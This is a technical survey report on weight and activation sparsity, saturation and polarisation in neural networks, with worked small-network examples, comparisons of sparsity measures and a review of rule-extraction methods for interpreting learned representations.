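# Network sparsity and the interpretability of learned representations

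## What does it mean for a neural network to be sparse, saturated or interpretable?

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. The weights are set by training rather than by a programmer. In most networks, nearly every connection ends up with a nonzero weight, so each unit depends on nearly all the units just before it. In a sparse network, most connections have weight zero, or most units output zero for any given input. Engineers want sparsity mainly because it makes networks smaller and cheaper to run. Some researchers want it because a person might be able to examine a sparse network and work out what it has learned.

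That hope goes back to the late 1980s. Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021), in *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, note that early work on networks with tens to hundreds of parameters already described the sparser versions as easier to interpret. They left open whether the same would hold for models with millions or billions of parameters. González (2017), in *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks*, wanted readable networks because people in fields such as health care and criminal sentencing favour models that can show the grounds for a decision. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, start from safety, because developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, and so cannot reliably control the result.

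### A network small enough to write out

Take three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each either 0 or 1; two hidden units, A and B, so called because they sit between input and output; and one output unit. Unit A multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the total z through an activation function. A common choice is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. Suppose training has produced these two units:

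A = σ(0.8x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.3x₃ − 0.1)

B = σ(−0.6x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.4x₃ + 0.2)

On the input (1, 0, 1), the total for A is 1.0 and its activation is 0.73. The total for B is 0 and its activation is 0.50. The output unit repeats the procedure with the activations of A and B as its inputs. If it computes σ(2A − B − 0.5), the network's output is 0.61. Units at the same depth form a layer. This network has one hidden layer, while a deep network has several. This network is dense because all of its weights are nonzero.

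The pair (0.73, 0.50) is the network's learned representation of that input. Nobody chose what A should stand for. Training determined its behaviour by changing the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduced the error at the output. Much of the appeal of neural networks is that they find useful features this way, but it also makes them hard to interpret. *Sparling* (Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama, 2023) notes that the values in the intermediate layers generally do not map to meaningful concepts. Unit A, for example, has an activation of 0.73 on (1, 0, 1), 0.67 on (1, 0, 0) and 0.62 on (1, 1, 1). It blends all three inputs in a way that no short phrase describes.

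### Few weights, few active units, or units that are on or off

Weight sparsity means that most of a network's connection weights are zero, and the same weights are zero for every input. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) study this in transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They argue that sparsity makes a network easier to interpret because a unit with only a few connections cannot easily spread one concept over many places.

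Activation sparsity means that most units are at or near zero on any given input, though different units may be active on the next. Hoefler and colleagues call this ephemeral sparsity because it lasts for only one example. In one extreme case, Gupta and colleagues tested a network on locating digits scattered over a 100-by-100-pixel image. With ten possible digits, there are 100,000 places where a unit could be active, and on average 4.5 of them should be active per image.

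A unit is saturated when small changes in its input barely change its output. A sigmoid unit saturates at both ends of its curve, where the slope is close to zero. The slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is 0.25 at z = 0 and about 0.00005 at z = 10. A saturated sigmoid unit is, for practical purposes, either on or off. Saturation describes a unit on one input, while polarisation describes how close its activations are to the two extremes over many inputs. Binarisation replaces each graded activation with one of two fixed values. Rewriting a network as logic requires binarisation or something like it. Alexander and Mozer, who matched the weights of small networks to symbolic rules, warned that activations in the near-linear middle of the sigmoid undermine the assumption that each unit outputs either true or false.

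With the right weights, the little network can have any one of these properties and lack the other two.

| Network | Unit A | Unit B | Nonzero weights into A and B | Activations over the eight possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few weights | σ(x₁ − 0.5) | σ(x₃ − 0.5) | 2 of 6 | always 0.38 or 0.62 |
| Few active units | max(0, 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ − 0.6) | max(0, 0.4 − 0.5x₁ − 0.3x₂ − 0.2x₃) | 6 of 6 | never both above zero; the nonzero values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 |
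| On-or-off units | σ(20x₁ + 20x₂ + 20x₃ − 10) | σ(50 − 20x₁ − 20x₂ − 20x₃) | 6 of 6 | always within 0.0001 of 0 or 1; both near 1 on six inputs |

The few-weights network is missing two thirds of its input connections, but both units stay in the middle of their range on every input, so neither is ever silent or saturated. The few-active network keeps every weight but uses a different activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU has no maximum output, so its units can be off but never fully on. In the on-or-off network, A is on when at least one input is on, and B is on unless all three inputs are on. Both units are saturated on every input, and both are active on most inputs.

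Whether a saturated network can also be sparse depends on the activation function. A sigmoid unit that is fully off outputs zero, so a network whose units are mostly off is both sparse and saturated. The hyperbolic tangent, another common choice, ranges from −1 to 1. A tanh unit that is fully off outputs −1, and zero is in the steep middle of the curve, so a perfectly saturated network has no activations near zero.

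These properties are independent in principle, but they affect each other in trained networks. González removed 98 percent of the weights from a hyperbolic-tangent network that computed a logical function of twelve inputs. The network became much less saturated, with the average distance of its activations from zero dropping from 0.73 to 0.38. Gao and colleagues saw weight sparsity and activation sparsity rise together in parts of their transformers.

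Many language models are also called "sparse" because they send each input through only some of their blocks of weights, a design known as mixture of experts. This report does not use the word in that sense. Gao and colleagues class such models as dense, since almost all the weights inside the blocks are nonzero.

### Pruning, circuits, sparse autoencoders and superposition

Researchers usually make a trained network sparse by pruning it. They remove the weights or units that seem to matter least, then train the network further so that the remaining ones can compensate. Removing whole units leaves a smaller network that is still dense, while removing scattered weights keeps the layers the same size but with some connections missing.

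A circuit is a subset of a network's nodes and edges that suffices for one behaviour. Gao and colleagues define a node as a single activation and an edge as a nonzero weight between two nodes. Barez and colleagues allow much coarser nodes, up to entire transformer blocks, so circuit sizes from different studies may not be comparable. Gao and colleagues test a circuit with mean ablation. They freeze every node outside it at its average activation over the training data and check whether the model still performs the task.

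A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent the activations of a model's layer as a few active features from a dictionary much larger than the layer. This makes the description of the activations sparse without changing the model.

Superposition is one proposed reason why such a dictionary might be needed. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions, which makes features less likely to match single units. A unit may then respond to several unrelated concepts (polysemantic) rather than to one (monosemantic). Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and that finding polysemantic units does not establish it.

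### What researchers have counted as easier to read

"Interpretable" has no agreed definition, and studies of sparsity use at least four. In work on rule extraction, a network is interpretable if someone can turn it into a short set of if-then rules that reproduces its outputs. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, also want rules for the hidden units. Other researchers ask that each unit match one concept a person would recognise, and Barez and colleagues add that changing the unit's activation should change what the model does with that concept. Gao and colleagues measure circuit size as the average number of edges a model needs across 20 small tasks in Python code. Under the fourth definition, an explanation is good if it lets a person predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried.

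Gao and colleagues also give an example of that last kind. In one of their models they found a circuit that tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and mislead the model, and it did. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses a newer and stricter sense of "interpretable", which concerns whether a single weight can have an explanation of its own.

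These standards can disagree, even on a network with two hidden units. The on-or-off network does as badly as possible on the number of edges, since it uses all six input weights. It does very well on the length of its rules, since "at least one input is on" and "not all inputs are on" describe it completely. In the few-active network, unit A responds exactly when x₁ is on together with x₂ or x₃. That rule is simple, but it leaves out whether the response is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. Gao and colleagues met the same difficulty in larger models, where the strength of some features carries information that a full explanation also has to cover.

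In larger networks the disagreements are harder to see and matter more. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that a network may never use a feature that people can describe well in words. Even two scores for the same kind of explanation can conflict. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) cites units whose explanations correlate very well with their activations but have a low F1 score, which penalises both missed activations and false alarms. It also cites a finding that units in the language model BERT that looked interpretable on one dataset seemed to do something completely different on another.

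Circuits have a similar problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes earlier work on small networks in which several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. A readable explanation may therefore not be faithful, meaning that it may not match the computation the network performs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says the field has no accepted measure of how faithful, complete or useful an explanation is. A claim that sparsity "improves interpretability" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which standard was used.

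### What simplification can cost

Making a network more readable tends to lower its accuracy and increase the computing it needs. Hoefler and colleagues describe a typical curve for ordinary pruning. Light pruning raises accuracy slightly because the network sheds noise it had learned, further pruning changes little over a long range, and then accuracy falls quickly. They found reductions in model size of 10 to 100 times without significant loss of accuracy. Those reductions were meant to save storage and time, however, and readability seems to require giving up far more. When Gao and colleagues made a model's weights sparser while holding its total size fixed, its circuits shrank and its predictions got worse. Their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability.

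The other tension is between a simple network and a simple explanation, which much of the literature treats as the same thing. Gao and colleagues distinguish the two. They call circuit size "only a proxy" for interpretability, and they spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits to find out what it did. The parity function, which is true when an odd number of inputs is on, shows how much the two can differ. A network can compute it for eight inputs with very few connections, by combining the inputs in pairs and then combining the results. A flat list of if-then rules over the inputs needs 128 rules with eight conditions each to express the same function.

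## What do measures of sparsity and polarisation capture?

A measure of sparsity turns a list of numbers into a single score. In a neural network, the list can be the weights, the activations of a whole layer on one input, or the activations of one unit over many inputs. The choice of list matters as much as the formula. Suppose a layer has ten units and exactly one is on for any given input. If a different unit is on for each of ten kinds of input, the layer can separate all ten. If the same unit is on every time, the layer's output never changes and so carries no information. The two layers are equally sparse when measured one input at a time, and the difference appears only when each unit is measured across inputs.

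### L0, L1, kurtosis and the Gini index

Take a list of N numbers and drop any minus signs, so that c₁ to c_N are all zero or positive. Four common measures are:

L0 = the number of entries that are not zero

L1 = Σ cᵢ

Kurtosis = Σ cᵢ⁴ / (Σ cᵢ²)²

Gini index = 1 − 2 Σ (c₍ₖ₎ / L1) × (N − k + ½) / N, where c₍₁₎ is the smallest entry and c₍N₎ the largest

A sparse list has a low L0 and L1 but a high kurtosis and Gini index. The list [0, 1, 3, 5], for example, has an L0 of 3, an L1 of 9, a kurtosis of 0.58 and a Gini index of 0.47.

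L0 is the most literal of the four measures. It suits pruned weights and the outputs of ReLU units, which can be exactly zero, but not the outputs of sigmoid units, which never reach zero. In the on-or-off network described earlier, unit A outputs about 0.00005 when all three inputs are off, and L0 counts that as active. One remedy is to count only entries above a small threshold, but then the result depends on the threshold.

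L0 is also hard to train with. Shrinking a weight from 0.3 to 0.2 leaves the count unchanged, so the count can't guide training towards smaller weights. L1 falls whenever a weight shrinks, so it is often used instead, but it depends on scale. Halving a ReLU unit's bias and all the weights into it, then doubling the weights out of it, leaves the network's output unchanged but halves the L1 of that unit's activations.

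Kurtosis uses fourth powers, so the largest entries dominate it. For a list with m ones and the rest zeros, it equals 1/m. Halving the number of active units from 100 to 50 raises kurtosis from 0.01 to 0.02, while halving it from two to one raises kurtosis from 0.5 to 1. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) found that kurtosis of random lists of zeros and ones rose sharply only once the lists were already very sparse. They considered this a problem for anyone using kurtosis as a training target.

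The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. It is 0 when all entries are equal and approaches 1 when a single entry in a long list accounts for the whole total. For a list of ones and zeros, it equals the share of zeros, so it gives no more information than counting the zeros. The index and the count differ when the active units have different strengths.

### Six criteria for a measure of sparsity

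Hurley and Rickard treat a list as sparse when a few entries hold most of the total. They compare fifteen measures on six criteria, four of which come from the study of economic inequality. They count zeros for L0 and negate L1 so that a higher score always means a sparser list.

| Criterion | What a good measure should do | L0 | L1 | Kurtosis | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Fall when a larger entry gives part of its value to a smaller one, without the two changing places | no | no | no | yes |
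| Scaling | Stay the same when every entry grows by the same factor | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rising Tide | Fall when every entry grows by the same amount (unless all are equal) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Cloning | Stay the same when the list is doubled by adding a copy of itself | no | no | no | yes |
| Bill Gates | Rise when one entry, already very large, grows further | no | no | yes | yes |
| Babies | Rise when the list gains a zero | yes | no | no | yes |

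Only the Gini index satisfies all six criteria. The Hoyer measure, (√N − L1/√(Σ cᵢ²)) / (√N − 1), comes closest, failing only Cloning.

The Robin Hood criterion is the hardest for the other three measures in the table to meet. Moving one unit from the largest entry of [0, 1, 3, 5] to the second smallest gives [0, 2, 3, 4]. Both lists have three nonzero entries and add up to 9, so L0 and L1 do not change. The Gini index drops from 0.47 to 0.36. Kurtosis also drops here, but it wrongly rises from 0.656 to 0.659 when [0.3, 1, 2] is changed to the slightly more equal [0.31, 0.99, 2].

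Some of the failures are easy to fix. Dividing the L0 count by the length of the list makes it pass Cloning. Replacing the sums in the kurtosis formula with averages, which is closer to how statisticians define kurtosis, makes it pass both Cloning and Babies. Neither change makes the measure pass Robin Hood.

The Gini index may also not be the best measure for someone trying to interpret a network. Suppose a unit has eight incoming weights, one of size 100 and seven of size 1. Its Gini index is 0.81, which is quite sparse, but its L0 is 8. To understand the unit, a person still has to check whether the seven small weights ever matter, as they might when the large weight's input is off. For that purpose L0, a plain count of connections, is the better guide, and Gao and colleagues use such a count to measure circuit size. The Gini index is better for comparing layers with different sizes or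 scales of activation.

### Measuring how close units are to on or off

González measures polarisation by the average deviation from the activation centre. The networks use the hyperbolic tangent, so the centre is zero and the distance from it is the absolute value of the activation a:

deviation = Σ |a| / (number of examples × number of hidden units)

The sum runs over every training example and every hidden unit in every layer. The score is 1 if all units are always at one extreme or the other, and 0 if they are always at the centre. Units whose activations are spread evenly across the range score 0.5, which is the natural point of comparison. González's twenty networks scored between 0.67 and 0.78 before any attempt to prune or polarise them.

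For a sigmoid unit, the equivalent is the mean of |2a − 1|. The two formulas match exactly because 2σ(z) − 1 = tanh(z/2).

González and colleagues turn the same quantity into a training penalty. For each hidden unit they compute r, the mean of |a| over the examples, and compare it with a target ρ of 0.99:

penalty = ρ log(ρ/r) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − r))

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.31 for a unit with r = 0.7, 0.07 at 0.9 and zero at 0.99. It is just as low for a unit that stays at 0.99 as for one that switches between −0.99 and 0.99, so the rest of the training objective has to keep the units useful. González and colleagues stop strengthening the penalty when the network's accuracy falls.

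Units with differently distributed activations can also have the same average absolute value. A unit that outputs 0.7 on every input has a deviation of 0.7, as does a unit that is fully on (1) or fully off (−1) for seven inputs in ten and zero for the rest. Averaging the squares distinguishes them, giving 0.49 for the first unit and 0.7 for the second.

Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2026), in *The proton structure one mode at a time*, use an average of squares to measure the saturation of a layer on a single input:

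saturation = (1/n) Σ tanh²(zᵢ)

Here n is the number of units in the layer and zᵢ is the total input to unit i before its activation function. The slope of the hyperbolic tangent is 1 − tanh²(z), so this score equals one minus the layer's average slope and directly measures saturation.

Chiefa and colleagues measured saturation in networks that estimate how a proton's momentum is divided among the particles inside it. The networks differed in the spread of their random starting weights. Before training, the average saturation of both hidden layers was above 0.7 with the widest spread and 0.000 with the narrowest. In the narrowest case, the hyperbolic tangent hardly alters its input, so each output of the network reduces to A·x + B·log x, where x and log x are the two inputs. This network could not fit the data, but few networks have a shorter description, so low saturation does not imply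 a complicated function.

A third approach counts how often a unit is near either end of its range. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, did this for networks that read *War and Peace* and the Linux source code one character at a time. These networks have memory cells controlled by gates, which are sigmoid units whose output multiplies another value. Karpathy and colleagues call a gate left-saturated when its activation is below 0.1 and right-saturated when it is above 0.9, and they plot the share of time each gate spends in each state. These cut-offs are generous enough that a gate can count as saturated while still responding noticeably to its input, since a sigmoid at 0.9 still has 36 percent of its maximum slope.

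All of these formulas assume an activation function with two flat ends. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) compares networks with many different functions, so it has to define saturation separately for each family, as outputs close to −1 or 1 for the hyperbolic tangent and close to zero for ReLU. A high saturation score for a ReLU layer therefore means that most of its units are silent, so the score measures activation sparsity. For a layer of hyperbolic tangent units, a high score means almost the opposite, so saturation scores from the two kinds of network are not comparable.

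"Saturated network" has a stricter meaning in theoretical work. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) uses it for the limit in which the weights grow without bound and every sigmoid becomes a step from 0 to 1. Real networks only approach this limit, but it shows how polarisation can rise while every input stays on the same side of a unit's midpoint. In the small dense network described earlier, unit A was σ(0.8x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.3x₃ − 0.1), with a polarisation of 0.22 over the eight possible inputs. Multiplying its weights and bias by 100 raises the polarisation above 0.999. A short rule then describes the unit completely, since it is on when x₁ is on, or when x₃ is on and x₂ is off. The scaling also removes the graded differences between inputs on the same side, so the network will be less accurate if later layers depended on them.

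### Three units over eight inputs

The measures disagree even on simple units. Suppose a network receives eight equally likely inputs, and three of its units, each with a range from 0 to 1, respond as follows. Unit A outputs 0 on seven inputs and 0.5 on one. Unit B outputs 0 on four inputs and 1 on the other four. Unit C always outputs 1.

| Measure | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of nonzero activations | 1/8 | 4/8 | 8/8 |
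| L1 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Kurtosis | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Gini index | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Polarisation (twice the mean distance from 0.5) | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of time below 0.1, and above 0.9 | 7/8 and 0 | 4/8 and 4/8 | 0 and 8/8 |
| Entropy of the on-off pattern, in bits | 0.54 | 1 | 0 |

The polarisation row is the mean of |2a − 1|. The last row uses the entropy of a unit's on-off pattern, which is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) for a unit that is on for a share p of the inputs. This entropy is how much an observer learns about the input, on average, from seeing whether the unit is on.

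Unit C is always on, so it has a perfect polarisation score but zero entropy, and it carries no information about the input. Unit B has the same polarisation score but the highest entropy possible for an on-off unit. Average polarisation alone therefore cannot distinguish a layer of units like B from a layer of units like C. The two shares that Karpathy and colleagues plot can distinguish them, unless the shares are added together.

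Units like C occur in practice. Karpathy and colleagues found several "forget gates", which control how much of a cell's memory survives from one character to the next, that were right-saturated almost all the time. A reader can learn almost nothing about the text from such a gate, but can infer that its cell keeps adding to its memory and hardly ever erases it. The reader can also replace the gate with the number 1, which leaves one fewer component to explain.

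Unit A is the sparsest of the three on every measure, yet it has the lowest polarisation. Its only nonzero response, 0.5, is halfway between on and off. That response is easy to interpret because it occurs for a single input, but a higher threshold for "on" can exclude it. The entropy in the table is based on a threshold of zero. If a researcher sets the threshold at 0.6 instead, A is never on and its entropy falls from 0.54 to zero.

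Sparsity also limits how much information each unit can carry. A unit's entropy is highest when it is on half the time, so below that point a sparser unit carries less information. Three units like B can identify all eight inputs if each encodes a different binary digit. If only one unit may be on at a time, at least seven units are needed, with "all off" representing the eighth input. Each unit in the sparse version may be easier to interpret, but there are more units to interpret.

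### The same information on different axes

All these measures treat each unit as a separate axis. Suppose two units have the activations (1, 0), which is a point on the first axis. Rotating the point by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). L0 rises from 1 to 2 and L1 from 1 to 1.41, while kurtosis falls from 1 to 0.5, the Gini index from 0.5 to its minimum of 0, and polarisation from 1 to 0.41. The rotation loses no information, because reversing it recovers the original values.

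The next layer can make that correction. If it used the weights (1, 0) to read the original pair, it can use (0.71, 0.71) to read the new one, and the total is 1 either way. The network's output is identical, but neither the activations nor the weights are still sparse. Weight sparsity therefore also depends on the choice of axes.

Signal engineers routinely use this. Hurley and Rickard describe how engineers separate mixed signals by first transforming them into a form in which they are sparse. A steady musical note, for example, is nonzero at almost every moment but contains only one frequency.

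The axes of a neural network are not entirely arbitrary, because an activation function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, and rotating the values before they reach it would change what the network computes. This somewhat favours features that line up with units, but does not guarantee them. If features lie along directions that span many units, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, a low sparsity score may only mean that the measurement used the wrong axes, and a sparse autoencoder is in effect a search for better ones.

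Measured sparsity also depends on which activation value is coded as zero. For example, a layer of ten hyperbolic tangent units might have one unit fully on at 1 and nine fully off at −1. The Gini index is calculated from absolute values, which all equal 1 here, so the index is 0. If "off" is recoded as 0, the index becomes 0.9, though the layer has not changed.

Some tests avoid the problem by measuring what information the whole layer contains. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, trained a network with 15 hidden units on nested sums such as (5 − (2 + 3)), which it read one symbol at a time. They trained a second, linear model to predict from the hidden units whether the next number should be added or subtracted. Its accuracy was 0.93 on expressions with nine numbers. Rotating the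 axes would not change the accuracy such a model can achieve, because its weights can compensate for the rotation. However, a good result shows only that the information is present somewhere in the layer, and does not show which units a person should look at.

### Whether "on" means one thing

Shuffling the entries of a list does not change its L0, L1, kurtosis or Gini index. Hurley and Rickard treat this as a basic requirement for any measure of sparsity. The polarisation and entropy formulas have the same property. But shuffling a unit's activations changes which inputs turn it on, and therefore what it responds to. A measure that is unaffected by shuffling cannot detect meaning.

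A unit might be on for pictures of cats and cars and off for everything else. Shown two cats, two cars and four other pictures, it produces four ones and four zeros, like unit B. A unit that is on only for cats does the same when shown four cats and four other pictures. Both units are perfectly polarised, equally sparse and equally informative by entropy, even though the first has two meanings and the second has one.

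The same thing happens in a network with three binary inputs, where a unit can be on for exactly four of the eight possible inputs in 70 ways. One such unit copies x₁, which takes a single condition to describe. Another computes parity, which takes four rules with three conditions each. Every measure in this section gives these two units the same score.

A unit can also score badly and still be easy to understand. Karpathy and colleagues found a cell that tracks the length of a line of text. Its value starts high and falls slowly with each character until the next line begins. It passes through the middle of its range on every line, so its polarisation is poor, and it is active most of the time. Forcing it to be either on or off would remove the count that makes it interpretable.

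Hupkes and colleagues ran into both difficulties when they examined their arithmetic network unit by unit. They repeated the saturation counts of Karpathy and colleagues and found the results hard to interpret, although the counts did suggest which cells were acting as memory. One hidden unit appeared to respond to minus signs but seemed to have other functions as well. Another changed sharply whenever the network had to switch from adding to subtracting, as a clean on-off unit should, but it had almost no weight in the layer that produces the final answer. Knowing what this unit tracked might therefore explain little about how the network reaches its answer.

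## Do sparse weights and on-or-off units make rules easier to extract?

Rule extraction turns a trained network into if-then rules or a logical formula. Anyone can check these rules against the network's outputs, so extraction tests readability more directly than a score for sparsity or polarisation does. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box, recording its outputs for many inputs and fitting rules to the pairs. A decompositional method writes rules for each unit and then combines them. Sparse weights and on-or-off units should mainly help decompositional methods, which, unlike pedagogical methods, explain what individual hidden units do.

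### How a unit becomes a set of rules

Suppose a hidden unit has 16 inputs, each either 0 or 1. To describe the unit exactly, a program may have to check 2¹⁶ = 65,536 input patterns. If pruning leaves the unit with three inputs, there are only 8 patterns to check.

On-or-off units reduce the number of input combinations a rule-extraction method has to search in the next layer. A continuous activation can take any value in its range, so the method first has to divide that range into levels. Ten hidden units with four levels each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, while ten with two levels each have 1,024. If a unit in the next layer has nonzero weights from only three of those ten two-level units, 8 combinations remain.

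These are worst cases. Many methods look only at the patterns that occur in the training data, so they never have to check a million combinations. Fewer levels still help these methods, because every threshold in a rule needs its own explanation in terms of the layer below. If one rule depends on whether a unit is above 0.3 and another on whether the same unit is above 0.7, the method has to explain that unit twice.

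Two small sigmoid units show when two levels are enough. Both have two inputs, but the weights differ.

| Inputs that are on | Weights 6 and 6, bias −3 | Weights 1 and 1, bias −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| One | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The unit with large weights computes OR, since it is nearly off when both inputs are off and nearly on otherwise. Rounding its output to 0 or 1 changes it by at most 0.05. Rounding the output of the unit with small weights also gives OR, but it discards the difference between 0.62, when one input is on, and 0.82, when both are. A later unit that switches on when this output passes 0.5 computes OR, while one that switches on at 0.7 computes AND. A single on-or-off rule for the unit with small weights would therefore miss one of these two uses of its output.

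### Early methods

Setiono and Liu's *NeuroLinear* describes a method by Blasig that forces units to be nearly on or off by restricting every weight to −6, 0 or 6 and every bias to −3 or 3. This makes units easy to read but limits what each can compute. For example, no single unit can compute the AND of two inputs, because with a bias of −3, one weight of 6 is enough to turn the unit on. The network needs another layer to compute it.

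Other researchers did not constrain the weights and assumed that the units would be nearly on or off. LiMin Fu's KT algorithm (1991) searches for sets of inputs whose combined weight is enough to switch a unit on. It tries rules with one condition first, then two, and so on, up to a fixed limit. Without the limit, the search would grow exponentially with the number of inputs. In one version, Fu made the sigmoid steeper during training to push units towards fully on or off. According to González, this raised accuracy in one of two experiments.

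Towell and Shavlik (1993) made the same assumption, and also used a steeper sigmoid to make it hold. They started with rules that experts already believed, built a network with one unit for each statement in those rules, and trained it on data. To get rules back out, they grouped each unit's weights into clusters, replaced every weight with its cluster's average, removed the clusters that made no difference, and retrained the biases. Inputs with equal weights are interchangeable, so the extracted rules can take the form "at least M of these N conditions hold". For instance, a unit with three weights of 6 and a bias of −9 is on when at least two of its three inputs are on, which would take three ordinary if-then rules to express.

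The method worked when the trained units still meant roughly what the experts had intended, but González notes that it worked less well when training had changed the hidden units too much. This seriously limits its use for finding out what a network has learned, since it works best when much of the answer is already known.

Ishikawa's approach needed no initial rules. In his structural learning with forgetting, every weight decays steadily during training, so only connections the task keeps reinforcing survive. He combined this with "hidden units clarification", a penalty that drives hidden units towards 0 or 1. According to a summary of the work for 1995 and 1996 in KAKEN, a database of Japanese research grants, forgetting alone did not give rules of suitable complexity. The project therefore trained several networks with different limits on the number of connections into each hidden unit,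 and chose among them with the Akaike information criterion, which balances a model's errors against its number of parameters.

The rules were short. Three rules with at most three attributes each accounted for 148 of 150 iris flowers, and four rules with at most two attributes each accounted for all 215 patients in a thyroid data set. Both problems are small, and the project had not obtained satisfactory rules for data that mixed continuous and discrete inputs.

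In *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, Setiono (1997) splits hidden units that still have too many inputs after pruning. The pruning step removes a weight into a hidden unit if its product with each of the unit's outgoing weights is small. The method then groups each unit's activations into a few values. If a unit has few enough inputs, the method writes rules for each value directly. Otherwise, it trains and prunes a new, smaller network with its own hidden layer to output those values, and repeats this until every hidden unit has only a few inputs. The rules for each unit are then readable, but there are more units and layers to describe.

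Setiono and Liu trained a network with four hidden units to detect heart disease from medical records, then pruned it to two hidden units and ten connections. The pruned network was right for 86 percent of patients in the training data and 80 percent in the test data. The first hidden unit kept only one input, the patient's sex, and its activations needed to be grouped into two levels. The second kept seven inputs and needed three levels. Two rules and a default answer could cover the six resulting combinations.

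A short phrase completely describes the first unit. The second is a weighted sum of seven inputs, which is much harder to understand until someone fills in the yes-or-no inputs. For a man with chest pain unrelated to angina and none of the other relevant risk indicators, the rule predicts no heart disease if his resting blood pressure plus 21.87 times a reading from his exercise electrocardiogram is at most 124.97. Every other combination of yes-or-no inputs has its own threshold. The set contains few rules, but each takes some arithmetic to use.

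### Pushing activations apart

Huynh, in *Improving Rule Extraction from Neural Networks by Modifying Hidden Layer Representation*, tested what happens when training itself pushes hidden units towards their extremes. Huynh, at the University of Maryland, added this term to the usual training error:

E₂ = −½ Σₚ Σ_q Σₖ (aₚₖ − a_qₖ)²

Here aₚₖ is the activation of hidden unit k on example p, and the sum covers every pair of examples p and q. Because of the minus sign, minimising the error favours hidden activations that differ between examples. A sigmoid unit's activations differ most when it is fully on for half of the examples and fully off for the other half. A unit that is on half the time is polarised rather than sparse, although Huynh calls the resulting encoding "sparser".

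The term also has an advantage over the penalty that González and colleagues later used, because it does not reward a unit that never changes. Huynh's derivation shows that the term pushes each activation away from its unit's average, whereas the later penalty is just as low for a unit that is always on as for one that switches.

Huynh compared ordinary training with the new method on four data sets, averaging 100 runs for each. The tasks were to classify noisy waves, locate proteins in yeast cells, rank applications to nursery schools and find splice boundaries in DNA sequences.

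| Data set | Rules, before and after adding the term | Accuracy of the rules | Weights left between inputs and hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 70 → 42 | 85.17% → 85.51% | 53 → 55 of 86 |
| Yeast | 91 → 75 | 51.88% → 51.95% | 17 → 18 of 27 |
| Nursery | 192 → 137 | 87.89% → 87.45% | 43 → 45 of 78 |
| Splice | 567 → 268 | 91.97% → 90.36% | 240 → 441 of 482 |

The number of rules fell in all four cases with little change in accuracy, although most people would still find 268 rules hard to read. The method failed on a fifth data set, of image segments, because accuracy fell as Huynh strengthened the term.

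On the DNA data, pruning removed half of the weights after ordinary training but only about 9 percent after training with the new term (last column). Huynh did not consider this important for data with discrete inputs, where the number of weights does not directly determine how complex the rules are. But it was an early sign that polarised units can make weights harder to remove.

### Twenty networks trained on known logic

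González and colleagues studied sparse weights and on-or-off units together in deep networks. They trained each network on a Boolean function, a logical formula whose inputs are true or false, so they could compare the extracted rules with the right answer. Nineteen of the functions were random combinations of AND, OR and NOT with 6 to 14 inputs, and one was the parity function with eight inputs. They first reduced each formula to a near-minimal form and left out any input that no longer appeared, so that pruning could not improve the rules just by discarding irrelevant inputs.

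Every network had three hidden layers of hyperbolic-tangent units. A network with six inputs had hidden layers of 12, 7 and 2 units, and one with 14 inputs had layers of 28, 15 and 2. Training continued until the network gave the right output for every possible input.

The pruning method, called weight sparseness pruning, tries each connection once:

1. Choose a connection between two units that have so far lost few of their other connections in that layer.
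2. Set its weight to zero and retrain the network in blocks of 1,000 passes through the data.
3. Keep the change if accuracy returns to within 1 percent of the original. Otherwise restore the old weights and move on to another connection.

Most pruning methods remove the smallest weights first, but this one spreads the deletions evenly so that no unit depends on most of the layer before it. The 1 percent allowance for lost accuracy matters because González found that pruning removed far fewer connections when no loss was allowed.

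For polarisation, González and colleagues used the penalty described earlier, raising its strength from zero in steps of 0.1, with 1,000 training passes after each step. When accuracy fell, they went back to the last acceptable network and pruned it with the penalty still in place.

The experiment compared three treatments: no retraining, pruning alone, and polarisation followed by pruning. It did not test polarisation alone, so it cannot separate the effect of polarisation on the rules from that of pruning.

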